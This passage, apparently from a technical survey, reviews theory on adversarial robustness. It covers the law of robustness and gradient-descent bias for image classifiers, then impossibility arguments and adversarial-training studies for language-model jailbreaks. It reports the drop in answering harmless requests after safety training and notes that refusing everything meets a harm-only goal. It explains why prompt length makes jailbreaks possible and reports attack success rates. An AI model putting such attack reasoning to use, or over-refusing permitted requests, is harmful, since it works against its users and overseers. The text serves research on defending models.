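In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) construct a much more robust classifier for such data, a network with one hidden ReLU neuron per training point. Each neuron outputs w·x + b if that number is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights w = 2xⱼ/d and bias b = −1, neuron j responds only to inputs near the training point xⱼ. A training point must then move at least 50 before the network changes its label. This network has about 100 million parameters (the number of points times the dimension), compared with about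 10,000 for the linear classifier.

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a similar relation holds much more generally, and called it the universal law of robustness. The law concerns a function f whose sign gives the predicted label. The Lipschitz constant L of f limits how steeply its output can change. For example, if f(x) = 1 and L = 1, the adversary must move x by at least 1 to change its label. The inputs are scaled so that their typical length is about 1.

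The law states that if a class has p parameters, any member that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

√(nd/p)

Keeping L near 1 therefore takes on the order of nd parameters. The reasoning combines concentration of measure with a count of functions:

- In a concentrated space, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant, with typical deviations of L/√d. The probability that it happens to fit the noise in n labels is therefore about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
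- A class with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, up to a logarithm in the exponent. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L².

For the CIFAR-10 training set, nd is 50,000 · 3,072, or about 154 million. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters | Smallest L with 50,000 images | Smallest L with 500,000 images |
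|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 175 |
| 500,000 | 18 | 55 |
| 5 million | 5.5 | 18 |
| 50 million | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 3.2 |

If the network stays the same size, ten times as much data makes a smooth fit about three times harder.

The table shows how the bound scales, but not how large a real network must be. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes the explicit constants, which divide the bound by at least 512. For 50,000 images, even under the most favourable assumptions, the proven bound exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. The paper also extends the law to several other kinds of data, including sequences in which each example depends on the previous one.

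The law's most important limitation is that it assumes noisy labels. Without noise, a small function class can fit any number of examples smoothly. In the earlier example with a gap between 0.4 and 0.6, a boundary at 0.5 has one parameter and is right on every input. When labels are noisy, a learner can still avoid the problem by accepting errors on mislabelled examples. The law therefore implies that a network must grow with the dataset if it has to fit every noisy label and stay smooth, but not that collecting data is harmful.

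*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption of a concentrated distribution. For arbitrary data, it proves that a neural network with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/p), which is weaker than the bound for concentrated distributions by a factor of √d. It also proves a lower bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for networks of any size. As in the result of Belkin and colleagues for interpolating classifiers, examples with conflicting labels get closer together as the sample grows, and any function that fits them all must be steep. In ten dimensions, the n^(1/d) bound doubles when the dataset grows by a factor of 1,024, but in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it hardly changes at any realistic dataset size.

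### Classifiers instead of smooth functions

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because dividing a network's output by 1,000 divides the constant by 1,000 without changing any predicted label. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore measure robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary.

The result assumes that every classifier in the class has a standard risk of at least ε, because the labels are noisy or the class is unsuitable. If the dimension d is high and the number of parameters p is at least the number of examples n, any classifier with nearly zero training error has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)). When p is about n, this bound is only of order 1/√d. A large average distance again requires on the order of nd parameters. In the accompanying experiments on MNIST and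 CIFAR-10, the distance grew with network width, and networks with larger distances had higher test accuracy.

This result is closer to adversarial robustness, but it doesn't determine robust risk, because a classifier can have a large average distance from inputs to the decision boundary while many inputs lie close to it. The paper's generalization bound also concerns standard error, not robust error on new examples.

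### From the law of robustness to robust generalization

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this question for squared loss. Suppose noise in the labels makes a loss of 0.25 unavoidable on new data, but a function has a training loss of only 0.01. If its Lipschitz constant is 2 and the adversary can move inputs by 0.05, the robust training loss is at most

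(√0.01 + 2 · 0.05)² = 0.04

The robust loss on new data is at least 0.25, so the robust generalization gap is at least 0.21. A smooth function that fits noise therefore has such a gap whenever the adversary is weak enough. A larger network may be able to fit the data smoothly, but that does not make the fit generalize to new examples.

Fitting the noise with a smooth function gets harder as the amount of data grows. More and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), the same order as without an adversary. For functions with a small robust loss, they derive another lower bound that depends on the perturbation size. This dependence seems to come from the proof, though they interpret it as a change in the behaviour of the Lipschitz constant. Any function that meets their conditions for some perturbation size also meets them for a size of zero, where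 their inequality gives a bound at least as high.

The link to the law also remains incomplete because these bounds don't include the number of parameters. As another possible connection, Hanneke and Shaeiri speculate, without a formal proof, that voting among hypotheses and enlarging a single network both provide the extra capacity that robust generalization needs.

### Gradient descent can settle on a fragile network

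A network may be large enough to be robust and still become fragile in training. Many settings of its parameters fit the same data, and the training algorithm is more likely to reach some of them than others. Researchers call this tendency the algorithm's implicit bias.

For two-layer ReLU networks trained with common losses, the bias can be stated precisely under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow reaches a small enough training loss, the direction of the parameters converges to a stationary point of an optimization problem, which is to make the parameters as small as possible while keeping every training example's score at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier without a bias term, solving this problem maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, but for a network it can instead put the boundary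 close to the training points.

The 10,000 points at right angles show why. In the robust network, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and bias −1. Halving the weights and setting the biases to zero makes the parameters smaller without changing the score of any training point. But each training point now lies at the activation threshold of every other neuron. By moving a plus point slightly toward all 5,000 minus points at once, the adversary can activate all of their neurons a little. A move of 2.8 changes the score from 1 to −1, while the robust network tolerates moves of up to 50.

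Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point has this weakness if the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and each label has a fixed share of them. With m training examples, a single perturbation of length about √(d/m), added or subtracted according to the label, makes the network misclassify all of them. This holds for any network width.

The theorem requires fewer training examples than dimensions, but in the paper's experiments, networks trained on more data were also fragile. With up to d^1.5 random training points, or about 31,600 when d = 1,000, a single small perturbation fooled the network on at least 92% of those points. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile.

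*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples and much larger samples. The data form k clusters with centres of length √d, nearly at right angles to one another, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. On the order of k examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for gradient flow to reach a low standard risk. A network with one neuron per cluster would tolerate perturbations of √d/8. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the trained network's prediction on almost every new input, if both labels are reasonably common. The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres, so it also works against other networks trained on the same distribution.

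The theorem covers sample sizes that grow faster than any power of d. Over this whole range, adding examples doesn't make the trained network robust. Widening the network doesn't help either, so having as many parameters as the law of robustness requires is not sufficient for robustness.

A very simple algorithm succeeds on some of the same data. If each cluster has a radius of about 1, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate and tolerates perturbations of order √d. The data are therefore sufficient and the computation is easy, so the failure is due to the algorithm used. This is the last explanation in Bubeck and colleagues' list, whereas every efficient learner of the kinds they consider fails on their own tasks.

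These theorems concern ordinary training on unaltered examples. They help explain why a large sample alone did so little to make the curve classifier of Kindermans and Staats robust, but not why robust error remains after adversarial training, which directly penalizes a network for being fragile near its training points.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) track gradient descent from small random weights on similar clusters. They prove that each neuron's weights become roughly an average of several cluster centres, whereas a robust network would have separate neurons for separate clusters. An adversary can exploit all the directions in the average at once, so the network is again vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k).

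They also prove that gradient descent finds a robust classifier if the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class. The network then learns the clusters separately, and combining its cluster predictions into the plus and minus classes gives a classifier that tolerates perturbations of order √d, the best possible. For a network that separates animals from vehicles, this would mean labelling the training images as cats, horses or trucks. In experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels improved robustness even without adversarial training.

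## Impossibility arguments about language models

Language models also fail under attack, when a user's prompt makes them produce text their developers trained them to avoid. As with image classifiers, there are two kinds of explanation. One is that such prompts exist for any model that keeps some tendency toward the unwanted behaviour, however much data its developers have. The other is that the model was trained on too few adversarial prompts, or on prompts that were too similar.

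### A model as a mixture of two sources

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the first argument. A language model assigns a probability P to every text. They write it as

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

as if a badly behaved source P₋ wrote a share w of all texts and a better-behaved source P₊ wrote the rest. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The theorem requires w to be above zero, along with two other conditions:

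- After every possible prompt, the next sentence from P₋ has an expected score of at most γ, which is a negative number.
- Text from P₋ stays recognizable. Each further sentence raises the logarithm of P₋(text)/P₊(text) by more than β on average, where β is positive.

For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt of about

(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an expected score below γ + ε.

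The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt, the odds that the model continues as P₋ rather than P₊ are

w/(1 − w) · P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose w is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After six sentences the odds of P₋ against P₊ are about even, and after eight they are 100 to 1. If training reduces w to one in a trillion, the adversary needs six more sentences to reach the same odds.

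Two common safeguards also just lengthen the prompt. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt length guaranteed to suffice grows by log(n)/β, or three sentences for n = 1,000 in this example. Under somewhat stronger conditions, placing a fixed instruction before the user's text increases that length by an amount roughly proportional to the length of the instruction.

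### The assumption that carries the result

The 2016 no-free-lunch theorem assumed an α-effective attack, which raises the lowest loss in a whole hypothesis class. The bad component P₋ has a similar role here. If the class is all models that meet the conditions with the same w, β and γ, an adversary can make every one of them behave badly. The prompt may differ from model to model, however, so this shows only that each hypothesis has its own attack, which is a weaker claim. The argument is also at the population level, since it doesn't involve the number of training examples.

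The result depends on the assumption that some component with positive weight stays bad after every prompt and stays recognizable. The mixture itself requires almost no assumptions, because any distribution is a mixture of two copies of itself and Bayes' rule applies to every mixture.

The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for any behaviour with non-zero probability, but the theorem needs more than that. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with probability 1%, independently of the others. No prompt can raise that probability. Any component of this model that stayed bad after every prompt must have zero weight, because it would produce long texts in which most sentences are bad, and the model's chance of producing such a text shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer.

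A model that fails the condition can still be vulnerable. Suppose a model has a good mode and a bad mode, and leaves the bad mode with probability 10% after each sentence. It has no permanently bad component, but a prompt that puts it in the bad mode makes the next sentence bad about 90% of the time.

### Shorter prompts and complete removal

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model, since a smaller w requires a longer prompt. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, an open language model, to behave badly and used them as stand-ins for P₋. For the behaviours they tested, they estimated log(1/w) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20, so the main part of the formula comes to between one and six sentences. A limit that short would also rule out many ordinary requests.

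The formula also gives only a prompt length that is enough for the adversary to succeed, and a shorter prompt may work. To guarantee that prompts below some length are safe, a developer would need to know the most that any single sentence can shift the odds.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) makes another argument that depends on unlimited prompt length. If one adversarial prompt exists, adding harmless text to it gives infinitely many. This doesn't establish how common such prompts are, and their number is finite if prompt length is limited.

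The theorem also would not apply if the bad component were removed completely. This does not require giving every bad sentence zero probability, as the example of the model that ignores its prompt shows. But testing could hardly confirm that the component is gone, because if w is one in a trillion, a million sampled texts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including any from P₋.

Partial removal may even backfire. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in a model after training with human feedback than before. If such training also doubled log(1/w), the main part of the required length would fall by 60%. They present this effect as a conjecture. They also recommend adjusting a model's internal representations while it runs, which the theorem does not cover.

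### Evidence for and against the mixture

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a similar idea by measuring how a model's predictions change as its prompt includes more examples of a behaviour. They fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples in the prompt brought those behaviours back. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior probabilities, while heavier fine-tuning also changed what the model had learned about each task.

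This pattern is consistent with the theorem, but also with other explanations. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, while three formulas with no Bayesian basis had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that it is not. If the order of the examples is irrelevant, a Bayesian learner's prediction should not change on average when it generates further examples and adds them to the data. They found violations of this rule in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their test rules out mixtures in which every component treats the examples as independent draws. It does not contradict Wolf and colleagues' theorem, whose components can be any distributions over text.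 Whether real models have a permanently bad component remains open.

### Training on short perturbations

The second kind of argument concerns what a model learns from adversarial training. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies adversaries who append a string of tokens (words or parts of words) to a request. Longer strings are more effective, but finding them during training takes a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on strings of length of order √M is enough to resist strings of length M.

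Their theorem is about a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains N solved examples with inputs of dimension d, followed by M more whose inputs the adversary can shift. The model then predicts the answer for a new input. If training uses M_train perturbed examples and the test uses M_test, the robust error is at most of order

d + d²/N + N² · (√M_test / M_train)⁴

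The last term stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test, so a test perturbation 100 times longer requires a training perturbation only 10 times longer.

Keeping the bound constant does not make it small. The paper also gives a more exact version of the bound, which has the following values for d = 20, N = 100, M_test = 100, standard normal inputs and shifts of up to √20.

| Perturbed examples in training | Upper bound on robust error |
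|---|---|
| 1 | 2,640 |
| 10 | 240 |
| 20 | 67 |
| 100 | 40 |

A model that always answers 0 has a robust error of 10, because no attack can change its answer. The bound is always at least four times that error, so it cannot show that the trained transformer does better than this model. The bound does suggest how protection depends on the two lengths.

The experiments are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. When training and testing used the same attack, its success rate correlated with √M_test / M_train at above 0.7 in every model. Training on 20-token strings reduced success rates by at least 30% for strings of up to 120 tokens. For one model, this training took 13.8 hours, while training on 50-token strings took 20.4 hours.

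Many other ratios also rise with the test length and fall with the training length, so these correlations do not favour the square root in particular. Training protected unevenly against other kinds of attack. One attack that does not append a string succeeded against the Vicuna model 84% of the time before training and 42% to 55% afterwards, and longer training strings did not steadily lower that rate. Another attack's success rate fell from 76% to zero once the training strings had 20 tokens.

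*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a related bound for training that perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its input. For a given embedding matrix with singular values σᵢ, the main part of the bound is proportional to

(sum of σᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where ε is the size of the training perturbation. The guarantee is weak if the matrix shrinks some directions much more than others and ε is small. With 20 singular values equal to 1 and ε near zero, this ratio is 20. If one of the values is 0.1 instead, the ratio is about 190,000.

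Both theorems are about how protection against one kind of perturbation carries over to another. Fu and colleagues' training objective averages over all possible regression tasks, so their result does not show how many training examples a model needs.

### Too few training prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models can refuse an elaborate attack and still answer the same request in another language or in the past tense. They attribute this to small training sets, citing Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning.

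Their remedy resembles the use of generated images for CIFAR-10. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, generates new prompts that fit a given harmful response. The model under training then learns to refuse these prompts while an adversary perturbs their embeddings.

The strongest attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 54% of the time when the model was trained on one generated prompt per harmful behaviour, and 22% of the time when it was trained on 16, with the same number of training updates. Training on the 16 least effective of 1,000 generated prompts left a success rate of 61%, which was higher than after training on a single effective prompt.

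The main comparison separates the effect of new prompts from the effect of perturbations. In this comparison, the full method's figure for the strongest attack is 32% instead of 22%.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Strongest attack succeeds | At least one of five attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbations of a fixed set of prompts | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 23% | 88% |
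| Generated prompts with perturbations | 32% | 36% |

Much of the error that remained after ordinary adversarial training therefore came from the narrow set of prompts. But the strongest attack generates its prompts by the same method as the training data, so the results in its column probably overstate how well the protection would work on unfamiliar prompts.

Hu and colleagues also bound the difference between the average robust losses on generated and real prompts. They prove that if the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event), and the robust loss is at most M in absolute value, then the averages differ by at most 2Mε. This result assumes an unlimited supply of generated prompts and doesn't establish how many would be enough. The value of ε for real language is also unknown.

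### No agreed perturbation set and no fixed label

For images, researchers mostly agree on a perturbation set, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and assume that these changes preserve the correct label. Text has no comparable standard. In the usual one-hot encoding of a vocabulary, any two different tokens are √2 apart, so a synonym is as far from the original word as a word that reverses the meaning.

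Language models have no agreed perturbation set, so each group chooses its own adversary. Wolf and colleagues allow any prompt of any length, while Fu and colleagues train against an adversary that can add a fixed number of tokens. Hu and colleagues train against embedding perturbations of any size and limit only the number of attack steps. Robust error rates from such different settings are not comparable, and the adversarial Bayes risk has no definite value until a perturbation set is agreed.

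The goal also differs. An image classifier should give the same answer after a small change to the image, while Hu and colleagues require only that the model never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. A model that refuses every request meets this requirement. If only harmful output counts as an error, the lowest possible robust risk is therefore zero for any perturbation set. The distribution can force errors only if the model must also be useful. For example, two people might send the same request, one for a legitimate purpose and one to cause harm. Any fixed response is then wrong for one of them, even if nobody alters the prompt.

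In practice, usefulness does decline. On a test of whether models answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46 after Hu and colleagues' training. It fell by the same amount after training on the fixed prompts.

Harm is also harder to label than the object in a photograph. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true score, but acknowledge that real scores can be ambiguous and depend on how much of the text one considers. Fu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both use automated judges to decide whether an attack succeeded, so their measured error rates include the judges' mistakes. Hu and colleagues also used their judge to select the training prompts, so a type of harm that the judge fails to detect could be missing from both the training and the test results.
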